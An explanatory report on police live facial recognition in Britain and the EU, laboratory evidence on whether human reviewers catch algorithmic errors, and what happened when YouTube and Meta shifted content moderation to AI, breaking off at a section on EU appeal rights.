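The police say the technology catches people they have good reason to look for. By Garbett's count, it led to 1,130 arrests in London in 2025, while officers stopped another 925 people and took no further action. Privacy International cites the force's annual report for a different period, in which 549 of 962 arrests were of people with a court warrant against them and 347 were of people the force itself wanted. Under a ban, police would have to find these people some other way or leave them at large. The force also says that deployments in Croydon since the start of 2024 have led to 249 arrests, and that 193 of those people have been charged or cautioned.

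Ministers have argued that data protection, equality and human rights law already govern facial recognition, and they now plan a specific statute. The High Court has upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on its use. Britain therefore differs greatly from Russia, where Glukhin could not find out what the police had done. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, reads the Strasbourg ruling as requiring detailed rules and safeguards rather than a ban. The judges expressly declined to decide whether facial recognition is justified in general.

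This is a good answer to the charge that British police are behaving like Moscow's. It is less convincing about the future, because the safeguards depend on later governments keeping them. Big Brother Watch quotes Mahmood, the home secretary, as wanting AI to achieve what Jeremy Bentham intended with his Panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching. She wanted "the eyes of the state" to be "on you at all times". She was describing her ambitions for the criminal justice system, but campaigners can fairly ask what would stop such surveillance from spreading to the wider public.

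### Europe's ban and its exceptions

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which includes live facial recognition. The Act's preamble says that the practice can "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance". The ban has exceptions for three purposes, and police may use the technology for them only when strictly necessary:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
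- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder or rape, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Each country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions, and can set stricter rules. Police can use the system only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for. They must also assess the effect on people's rights, register the system and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data.

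London's crime hotspot deployments, with watchlists of more than 10,000 people, would be very hard to fit within these limits. Big Brother Watch wants Britain to adopt the EU's rules as a minimum.

The ban has large gaps. The Act does not cover national security, and this part of it does not apply to shops that scan customers for their own purposes. The ban also does not forbid police from searching existing images for a face. This last gap matters because the Moscow police apparently identified Glukhin from pictures on Telegram before any live camera found him. He said they had gone to his home an hour before they arrested him in the metro. A ban on live recognition alone might only have delayed his arrest until he got home.

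Hungary soon tested how well EU law could restrain a government that wanted to use facial recognition against a protest. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that let police ban the Budapest Pride march and use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. Civil liberties groups argued that this violated the AI Act because attending a march is not a serious crime. Part of the dispute was whether searching with recently recorded images counted as "real-time" use. No EU institution had stopped the plan by the day of the march, 28 June. More than 100,000 people came anyway, and the police later said they would not fine them.

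## Can people catch a machine's mistakes?

Most arguments about human oversight depend on how often reviewers notice a machine's mistakes. People who want a human decision before a platform or police force restricts someone expect reviewers to catch a good share of the errors, whereas Green thinks agencies should assume reviewers will fail until tests show otherwise. Psychologists and computer scientists have run such tests since the 1990s, mostly on students and online volunteers but also on some officials, bank staff and forensic specialists. None of the experiments described here tested working content moderators.

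### Students in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the classic experiment on automation bias, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They trained 80 students to monitor a simple flight simulator and told them that its gauges were always right. Half of the students also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. These students knew that the computer was very reliable but could make mistakes.

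When the computer failed to report a problem that the gauges showed, students using the computer responded only 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same problems 97% of the time. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation in about 65% of cases.

Psychologists call missing a problem an omission error and following a wrong recommendation a commission error. An officer makes an omission error by overlooking a wanted man because the camera raised no alert, and a commission error by approving a false match.

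The students had little at stake, and their computer was a 1990s program with scripted mistakes. But unlike people who review faces or posts, they could have found out in every case whether the computer was right by glancing at the gauges.

### Risk scores and stereotypes

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked more than 500 online participants to predict whether American defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and showed some participants a computer's risk score. Seeing the score made people's predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the score alone. People also could not tell how accurate they or the score had been. Those who saw the score gave Black defendants higher risk estimates and white defendants lower ones.

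Two years later, Green and Chen ran a larger experiment with 2,140 members of the public, who both predicted risk and decided whom to detain. The score again improved their predictions, but it also made them more sensitive to risk when they decided, which increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9%.

Officials might follow advice only when it suits their prejudices. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. The 904 participants in the second experiment were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or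 the expert.

In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants did not follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that they were wary after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate parents who claimed childcare benefits. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. The evidence for selective use of advice is therefore weakest for civil servants, the group people worry about most.

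### A warning that changed very little

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a system that discriminated. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 people in Germany and Italy who worked in human resources or banking. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. One third of the participants decided alone, one third had advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans, and one third had advice from an AI that did not use gender or nationality.

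The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, adds that the researchers told people using the biased AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

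People who used an unfair AI followed it as often as others followed a fair one, and it made their choices less favorable to women and Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, since Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality.

The experiment's figures don't support the conclusion that people obey machines. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, but with only two applicants to choose from, a coin toss would have matched the advice about half the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the study, wrote in an earlier summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The experiment is better evidence that a warning about bias does not make people more careful with a system's advice.

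Participants also had a financial reason to accept biased advice. The biased AI was about seven percentage points more accurate than the fair one on the data used to build it, and participants were paid for performance rather than fairness, as people are in many workplaces. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair.

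### When a person and a machine do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone, by a small but reliable 0.23 standard deviations. The pairs did better than people working without AI, by a fairly large 0.64 standard deviations.

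Both sides of the argument can cite these numbers. Police officers should make better decisions with a good algorithm than without one, but adding an officer to a good algorithm won't necessarily make it more accurate.

People and AI together usually did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Perhaps someone who is good at a task is also good at knowing when to overrule a machine. If so, reviewers improve accuracy most when the machine is weak and may reduce it when the machine is strong.

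The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they tested AI systems much weaker than today's. They also covered very different tasks, and the pairs did better at creating content than at making decisions. An average across all of them is weak evidence about any particular job, such as comparing faces.

### Passport officers and strangers' faces

People can recognise a friend in a poor photograph, which may lead them to overestimate how well they can match strangers. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked thirty officers at Sydney's passport office to compare students standing in front of them with photographs on a laptop. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones.

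This task was easier than catching a real fraudster, because the photographs were only a few days old and each impostor was just the best lookalike the researchers could find among 17 students of the same sex. On a standard face-matching test, the officers scored 79%, slightly below the general population's average of 81%. Officers with decades of service did no better than recent recruits, though some individuals made no errors.

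Choosing a matching face from a list is harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), software searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces most similar to an applicant's. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant's earlier photograph or say that it was not among the eight.

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
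|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who used the software at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Half of the lists contained the applicant, so someone who always answered "not there" would have caught no frauds but still scored 50%, slightly more than the passport officers.

The software made the task harder because it was good at finding similar faces. A search of a million faces finds closer lookalikes than a researcher could find in a classroom. Better software won't remove this problem, because whenever the person being searched for isn't in the database, the list can contain only lookalikes.

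The system in that experiment is long out of date, but an Italian study with a more recent algorithm found similar problems. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, imitated the system Italian police use, which returns 50 candidates per search. They asked 180 untrained people to find a face in these lists. When the right person was missing, participants still picked someone from 28% of the lists if they saw the faces in a grid, and from about 40% if they saw them one or four at a time. Many of the faces were AI-generated, and a trained police operator might do better.

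### How a machine's verdict moves the threshold

None of this separates the effect of automation bias from that of task difficulty. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and gave them 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw each pair labeled as the same person or different people, with the judgment attributed to a computer. Others saw the same labels but believed they came from a human, and the rest saw no labels. Each pair was labeled "same" for half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different" for the other half, so the labels contained no useful information.

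| Label | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Howard and his co-authors interpreted these figures using signal detection theory, which separates two parts of a judgement. One is how well a person can tell matching faces from different ones. The other is how alike two faces must look before the person calls them a match, a threshold similar to the one engineers can adjust in the software. The labels had no clear effect on the volunteers' ability to tell faces apart, but they did change this threshold.

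A live facial recognition alert works like the "same person" label, so any bias pushes the officer towards accepting the match. But the bias in this experiment was modest. Volunteers with no label made false matches 19% of the time, and the "same person" label added six percentage points. Hiding the label would have prevented only a minority of the false matches. A human's verdict swayed volunteers as much as a computer's did.

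Numerical scores have less consistent effects. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a picture of a robber and three candidates, each with a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the candidate with the 98 as looking most like the robber, but they were no more likely to identify that candidate as him. More worryingly, about three-quarters of participants identified one of the candidates as the robber, although none of them was thought to be him.

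In a second task, the researchers attached random background information to the candidates instead of scores. Participants most often picked the candidate who supposedly had a record of similar crimes. Many facial recognition systems display such records, so details that have nothing to do with the face can mislead a reviewer.

### A nearly perfect adviser

Newer algorithms make so few mistakes on ordinary photographs that researchers have to add errors themselves. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), an algorithm got all 78 pairs of faces right. The researchers then reversed six of its answers, so that its advice was correct 92.3% of the time, and told their 129 participants that figure.

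Participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds and gave an answer. They then saw the system's answer and could change their own. Seeing the system's answers raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have scored 92.3% by accepting all of them. They must therefore have rejected at least one in seven of the system's correct answers.

Participants were also bad at catching the system's mistakes. On the six pairs with wrong advice, seeing the advice reduced accuracy by 31% when participants had ten seconds to look, and by about 45% when they had less time. People who had initially been right switched to the wrong answer after seeing the advice, especially if they had been guessing.

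These participants trusted the system too little when it was right and too much when it was wrong, so telling reviewers to be more sceptical would not have solved both problems. But unlike an officer with two images on a screen, participants couldn't look again after seeing the advice, because the faces had already disappeared.

### Averaging two independent judgements

People and algorithms can do better together if neither sees the other's answer first. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested 184 people and four algorithms on difficult pairs of faces in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. The people included 57 forensic examiners, who compare faces for court cases, and 13 super-recognizers, who have an unusual natural talent for recognizing faces. The specialists had three months to finish.

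The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that someone would rate a random matching pair as more alike than a random non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The median was 0.93 for examiners, 0.83 for super-recognizers and 0.68 for students. The algorithms' scores rose from 0.68 for one built in 2015 to 0.96 for the best one from 2017.

The researchers then averaged each examiner's rating with the best algorithm's score. The median rose to a perfect 1.0, higher than when they averaged two examiners' ratings. Averaging works because different mistakes tend to cancel out. But a reviewer who has already seen the machine's result is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

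This result shows that human judgement can improve accuracy even when it is combined with an algorithm that is more accurate than most experts. However, adding the 2015 algorithm to an examiner's judgement did not help, so the algorithm has to be good. All four algorithms are now old, and a newer one that makes fewer mistakes would leave an examiner less to correct. The examiners also had weeks to study images that a police officer in the street might compare for a few seconds.

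### What a reviewer does to 1,000 alerts

A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong alert or rejecting a right one. Suppose that 4% of a system's alerts are wrong, close to the interim figure from Western Australia, and that the reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong alerts and 5% of the right ones.

Out of 1,000 alerts, 40 are wrong and 960 are right. The reviewer rejects 24 of the wrong ones and accepts 16, but also rejects 48 of the right ones. The share of accepted alerts that are wrong falls from 4% to 1.7%, which helps innocent people. But the total number of mistakes rises from 40 to 64, and two-thirds of the alerts the reviewer rejects are correct.

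The check is therefore worthwhile only if stopping the wrong person is more than twice as bad as letting a wanted person walk past. Many people would say it is when the wanted person has an unpaid fine, but not when they are suspected of planning a murder.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 alerts at other rates. Two rows use the error rates of the Sydney passport officers and of the Maryland volunteers who saw the label "same person".

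| Case | Alerts that are wrong | Wrong alerts rejected | Right alerts rejected | Wrong alerts let through | Right alerts lost | Accepted alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4% | 60% | 5% | 16 | 48 | 1.7% |
| Rubber stamp | 4% | 10% | 1% | 36 | 10 | 3.6% |
| Sydney passport officers | 4% | 86% | 6% | 6 | 58 | 0.6% |
| Maryland volunteers | 4% | 75% | 28% | 10 | 269 | 1.4% |
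| More accurate system | 0.5% | 60% | 5% | 2 | 50 | 0.2% |
| Less accurate system | 45% | 60% | 5% | 180 | 28 | 25.6% |

The volunteers would catch 30 of the 40 wrong alerts but also reject more than a quarter of the correct ones. Their face pairs were chosen to be difficult, so people would probably do better with clear images.

The same reviewer can be valuable with one system and nearly useless with a more accurate one. With the less accurate system, the reviewer rejects 270 wrong alerts and only 28 right ones, though a quarter of the accepted alerts are still wrong. With the more accurate system, the reviewer rejects three wrong alerts and 50 right ones.

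In general, a reviewer reduces the total number of mistakes only if

Human review of a system's alerts leads to fewer mistakes than accepting every alert only if reviewers reject more wrong alerts than right ones. When most alerts are right, reviewers can reject a larger share of the wrong alerts than of the right ones and still add more mistakes than they correct.

A reviewer who rejects 60% of wrong alerts and 5% of correct ones improves total accuracy only if more than 7.7% of alerts are wrong. As software improves and produces fewer wrong alerts, reviewers must reject fewer correct ones to keep improving accuracy, or supporters of human review must justify it on other grounds.

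### What the laboratory leaves out

These rates may not hold in real work, where errors are much rarer. In most face-matching experiments, half of the pairs show different people. White, Dunn and colleagues cite a study in which participants became worse at spotting mismatches when only 10% of pairs were mismatched. A reviewer who has approved 30 correct alerts in a row may be slow to notice that the next one is wrong. If so, the 60% in the example could be optimistic.

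Experience does not reliably help people catch mistakes. Passport officers seldom find out whether they were right, so they learn little from years of practice. Experience with a machine could also make reviewers less careful. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants trusted a face-matching system more after using it. However, specialist examiners did much better than ordinary passport officers, although it is unclear whether they learned their skill or took the job because they already had it.

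Real reviewers also work under different time limits from people in experiments. Hua and colleagues cite passport control targets of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller. That is far longer than their participants had, but it must cover the whole encounter. Time pressure made those participants follow the system more often, but did not clearly make them accept more of its mistakes. Each person saw only two mistakes at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect. Long shifts are another problem. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites studies in which people became much worse at spotting mismatches during a single long session.

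Volunteers in an experiment lose little or nothing if they are wrong. Higher stakes might make an officer look more carefully, but might also lead the officer to follow the machine to avoid blame. Officers and moderators can also use information that most experiments exclude. An officer can ask a person's name, and a moderator can read the conversation around a post.

Some studies of real decisions are more encouraging. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites research on an American child welfare hotline where the software sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They presumably had other information about the family that made the score look wrong. But the paper also cites a study of bail in Kentucky,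 where judges were more likely to override the recommended default and set harsher terms for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

Lee and colleagues also ran their own experiment at a selective American university, using 19,545 real applications. They built two equally accurate models that gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and randomly chose which score the admissions officers would see. A higher score made almost no difference to an applicant's chance of admission, so the officers were clearly not rubber-stamping the software. But the experiment can't show whether they weighed the score sensibly or mostly ignored it, because there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit.

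## What happened when platforms replaced reviewers with AI

Two large companies have published figures from before and after they cut back on working content moderators, a group the laboratory experiments did not test. YouTube sent many of its reviewers home in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and let software remove more videos by itself. Meta began giving much of its reviewers' work to large language models in 2025 and announced a broader change in March 2026.

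YouTube's change is easier to study than Meta's because it was sudden and temporary. Meta's is gradual and still under way, and most of the evidence about it comes from the company, its employees or users it has banned.

### YouTube casts a wider net

In normal times, human reviewers clear millions of machine-flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020).

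With far fewer reviewers, YouTube chose to remove videos that nobody had checked rather than flag less and leave more violations up. It knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

To soften the effect, YouTube generally did not issue strikes (penalties that can eventually close a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed. It also assigned extra staff to appeals.

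| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 | about 271,000 |
| Videos restored | about 41,000 | about 161,000 | about 29,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 11% |
| Appeals per 1,000 removals | 27 | 29 | 48 |
| Videos restored per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 | 5 |

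The 2020 figures come from YouTube. Tubefilter (2020) reported those for removals, MyJoyOnline those for appeals, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* those for restored videos. Google (2022) published the later figures.

Users appealed against nearly the same share of removals in both quarters of 2020, but their chance of success doubled. The simplest explanation is that removals had become about twice as likely to be wrong. This doesn't mean half of all removals were wrong, because about 97% drew no appeal, and people who have broken the rules are presumably less likely to appeal.

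YouTube lost its reviewers and set its automated systems to remove more videos at the same time, so we can't tell how many mistakes the reviewers would have prevented at the old settings. People in lockdown also uploaded more videos. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, that June the company changed how it counted appeals.

Facebook had the same shortage of reviewers as YouTube but enforced its rules less, according to International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*. This put the two companies on opposite sides of the trade-off between wrongful removals and missed violations.

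In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that reviewers were coming back. Tubefilter quotes him as saying that machines couldn't be "as precise as humans", and YouGov reports that he thought computers missed cultural context and nuance. By the third quarter of 2022, appeals succeeded less often than before the pandemic. The returning reviewers may partly explain this improvement, but YouTube could also have improved its software in those two years.

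The classifiers of 2020 were far worse at interpreting context than today's language models, so YouTube's error rates from that year are a poor predictor of how often Meta's new systems will make mistakes.

### Meta's plan and its tests

Meta had recently blamed automation for its moderation mistakes. It estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, excluding large spam attacks. It then reduced its efforts to find minor violations. Wrongful removals fell by half, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025), but total removals also fell by as much as half, so Meta may have made fewer mistakes mainly by removing less.

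Language models were supposed to let Meta automate more without bringing the mistakes back. They took over about half of all human review requests in 2025, and Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to Financial Times figures cited in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The Financial Times expected the change to save billions a year, but Meta says its reason is quality rather than cost.

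In March 2026, Meta said that over the next few years it would rely less on the outside vendors that employ many of its moderators. It also published early test results. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports of accounts impersonating the most copied celebrities fell by more than 80%.

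The sexual solicitation result is the most relevant because it compares AI with people doing the same job. The scam result is a good reason to add AI, but it does little to justify removing reviewers, who could have kept working alongside it.

Since June, Meta has also said more broadly that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more real violations. It gave the same figures in July and in November, when it attributed them to its "latest tests".

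Meta's routine statistics don't suggest that accuracy has collapsed. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company's "enforcement precision", the share of its removals that are correct, was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. In the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram. Precision barely changed on Facebook and improved on Instagram, but the figures combine decisions by people, older classifiers and language models, so they can't show which of these was responsible.

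A small error rate still affects a lot of people. Meta reported in 2025 that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of what people posted. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that this came to about 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months, or more than half a million a day in total.

### What Meta's employees say

On 25 November 2026 The Guardian published anonymous accounts from several Meta employees. One described moderation by "skeleton teams". Some teams had lost half or even two-thirds of their staff, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, a Romanian summary of the article. Meta was cutting both low-paid contractors and the full-time employees who handled more complicated cases. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that one employee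 tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

The employees said the AI often gets context wrong, particularly outside English, and removes posts it should leave up. Because software works much faster than people, it can also make mistakes on a larger scale.

Meta employees also found the system opaque. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that Meta combines language models with older filtering algorithms, and that thousands of constantly changing factors affect how it ranks and classifies a post. This complaint is serious, but it also weakens the employees' other claims, because someone who sees a bad removal may not know whether a new model or an old filter caused it.

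Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone, that claims of political bias are baseless and that users can appeal. It also repeated its test results.

Both sides could be right. The new models might make fewer mistakes overall but more in areas such as Amharic or political satire. The remaining mistakes might also last longer because the specialists who used to fix them have gone. Employees whose colleagues are losing their jobs have a reason to think the work is hard to automate, and Meta has at least as strong a reason to think it's easy.

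### The wrongful bans

Losing an account usually does more harm than losing a post. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation from July. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, accusing the couple of fraud and deception, and it rejected their appeal a week later. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

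Meta said that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence that language models are worse than people, but they still suggest that Meta closes accounts over serious accusations without adequate checks.

The complaints also began before the March announcement. thepublic.info's *Facebook leaves no room for appeal* cites the BBC as saying that more than 500 Facebook and Instagram users contacted it about bans in 2025, and that Meta often lifted bans once the BBC asked about them. These complaints don't show how common wrongful bans are, because people who deserved their bans rarely contact a journalist and most wrongly banned users probably don't either. Outsiders also can't easily check a sample of bans, because platforms rarely send Appeals Centre Europe the content behind a suspension.

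### Repro Uncensored's count

The most widely quoted figures come from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship of organisations working on gender, health and justice. Reports of the Guardian article cited 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the 657 incidents were spread across all platforms and 44 countries, with 514 on Meta's. Meta's monthly rate was still nearly five times that of 2025.

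According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the 2025 total included severe restrictions as well as removals, and was up from 81 incidents in 2024. Much of the increase came from a wave of restrictions that began in October, months before Meta's announcement.

This count can't be used to work out an error rate because it doesn't show whether a decision was wrong or whether AI made it. In Brazil, accounts supporting President Lula disappeared from Instagram shortly before the presidential runoff, but Meta said that most of its removals there followed court orders or election rules. The count also depends on who reports an incident, and news coverage of the October wave may have led more organisations to come forward. 7amleh's *Quarterly Report* (2026), a similar count of restrictions on Palestinian content, warns that changes may reflect reporting activity rather than enforcement.

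The count is more useful as a list of cases to investigate. A fivefold rise among organisations that give abortion advice or support gay people is a good reason to ask Meta for the records, even if much of it has an innocent explanation.

### What counts as a mistake?

Meta can only say that AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people if it has a correct answer for every post in the test. People presumably supply those answers, and they disagree about hard cases. Meta also trains its models on reviewers' past decisions. If reviewers have tended to misread an Arabic dialect, the models will learn the same mistakes, and similar reviewers marking the test will count them as correct.

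Meta estimates the prevalence of a violation by having reviewers label a sample of what users see, so the estimate depends on how they label it. In late 2025, measured adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent increase to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work. Changes in labelling can therefore shift measured prevalence by far more than the 10% and 13% improvements that Meta claims for its AI.

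Meta also said in that report that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. It later credited language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. The models may well have reduced it, but some of the drop could come from the change in measurement.

Meta says that its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. However, a system can process a language without moderating it well. Infobae notes that Meta did not explain in its published statements which languages its tests covered, how it ran them or what it counted as an error, and that nobody independent has verified the results.

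An average can also hide a few terrible mistakes. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, ten of which falsely accuse someone of sharing child abuse images. If a model makes 870 mistakes and 30 are false accusations of that kind, the total falls by 13% but those accusations triple. For this reason, the Oversight Board wants companies to keep testing their systems on the users who are most at risk. Averages over time can also hide short spikes in errors. A bug in late 2025 more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what the company called a very brief period, while its error rate for the rest of the quarter stayed about the same.

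There are few tests by other companies, and none is conclusive. In August 2025, staff at Zefr, which helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos, published *AI vs. Human Moderators*, a comparison of human reviewers with six language models on 1,500 videos. People scored 0.98 and the best models 0.91 on a measure that combines precision with the share of unsuitable videos found, where 1 is perfect. Human review cost nearly 40 times as much as the cheapest models. But Zefr sells this kind of service, the task was to protect brands rather than to decide what users may post, and the models are now well out of date.

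### TikTok, X and the EU's records

TikTok has probably automated more of its moderation than any other large platform. In August 2025 the BBC reported that TikTok was putting hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk, and the company said that over 85% of its removals were already automated. Some of the British work was due to move to other European offices and outside contractors, so we can't tell from the number of jobs lost how many people AI replaced.

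The DSA should make such changes easier to follow. Platforms must send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, stating whether automation was involved, and publish regular reports with totals and error rates. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million of these records with the reports of eight platforms for the second half of 2025.

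In the database, TikTok recorded most of its decisions as fully automated, while X recorded almost all of its decisions as manual. X also made its decisions almost instantly, which is hard to believe of human moderators. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions on its own initiative under its content rules, but the database contained only 170,000 of them. Some companies may mean different things by "automated", but whatever the reason, nobody can rank them by how much they rely on automation.

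The error rates are just as hard to interpret. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of violations that the system caught.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
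| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Because violations are so rare, Facebook could report an accuracy that rounds to 100% while missing nearly half of them. In the earlier example of 100 million harmless posts and 100,000 violations, a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its software misses more than 99% of violations. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that software had found 95% of the videos YouTube removed that spring. The two figures measure different things, since software can find most of the videos a platform removes while missing most of the videos the platform should remove. But 0.15% is so low that YouTube probably calculated it in an unusual way or made a mistake.

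Facebook's precision was 96% in the EU report and just over 90% in Meta's worldwide figures for roughly the same period. Both may be correct, since the first covers automated systems in the EU and the second covers all removals everywhere, but Meta can quote whichever figure it prefers.

The reports were also supposed to give error rates for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would have helped test what Meta's employees say about languages other than English. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube grouped the figures by country instead, so a figure for Belgium, for example, combines Dutch, French and German.

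In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) used the database to check whether platforms changed their moderation around the June 2024 European Parliament elections. They found no meaningful change across 1.58 billion decisions, but could not tell whether the platforms had moderated as usual or the database had failed to show a change. Anyone using the same records to measure the effect of replacing reviewers will face the same problem.

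## Do appeals put wrong moderation decisions right?

Platforms that let software act first depend on appeals to correct its mistakes. Meta argued to EU privacy regulators that its appeals already gave users meaningful human involvement. That argument holds only if people with a good case appeal and whoever hears the appeal looks at the decision afresh.

### From a notice to a court

Under Article 17 of the EU's DSA, a platform that removes or demotes a post, suspends an account or cuts off a creator's income must send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must give the rule or law the platform applied, the facts it relied on, whether it used automation and how the user can contest the decision.

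Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, as heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* explains. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

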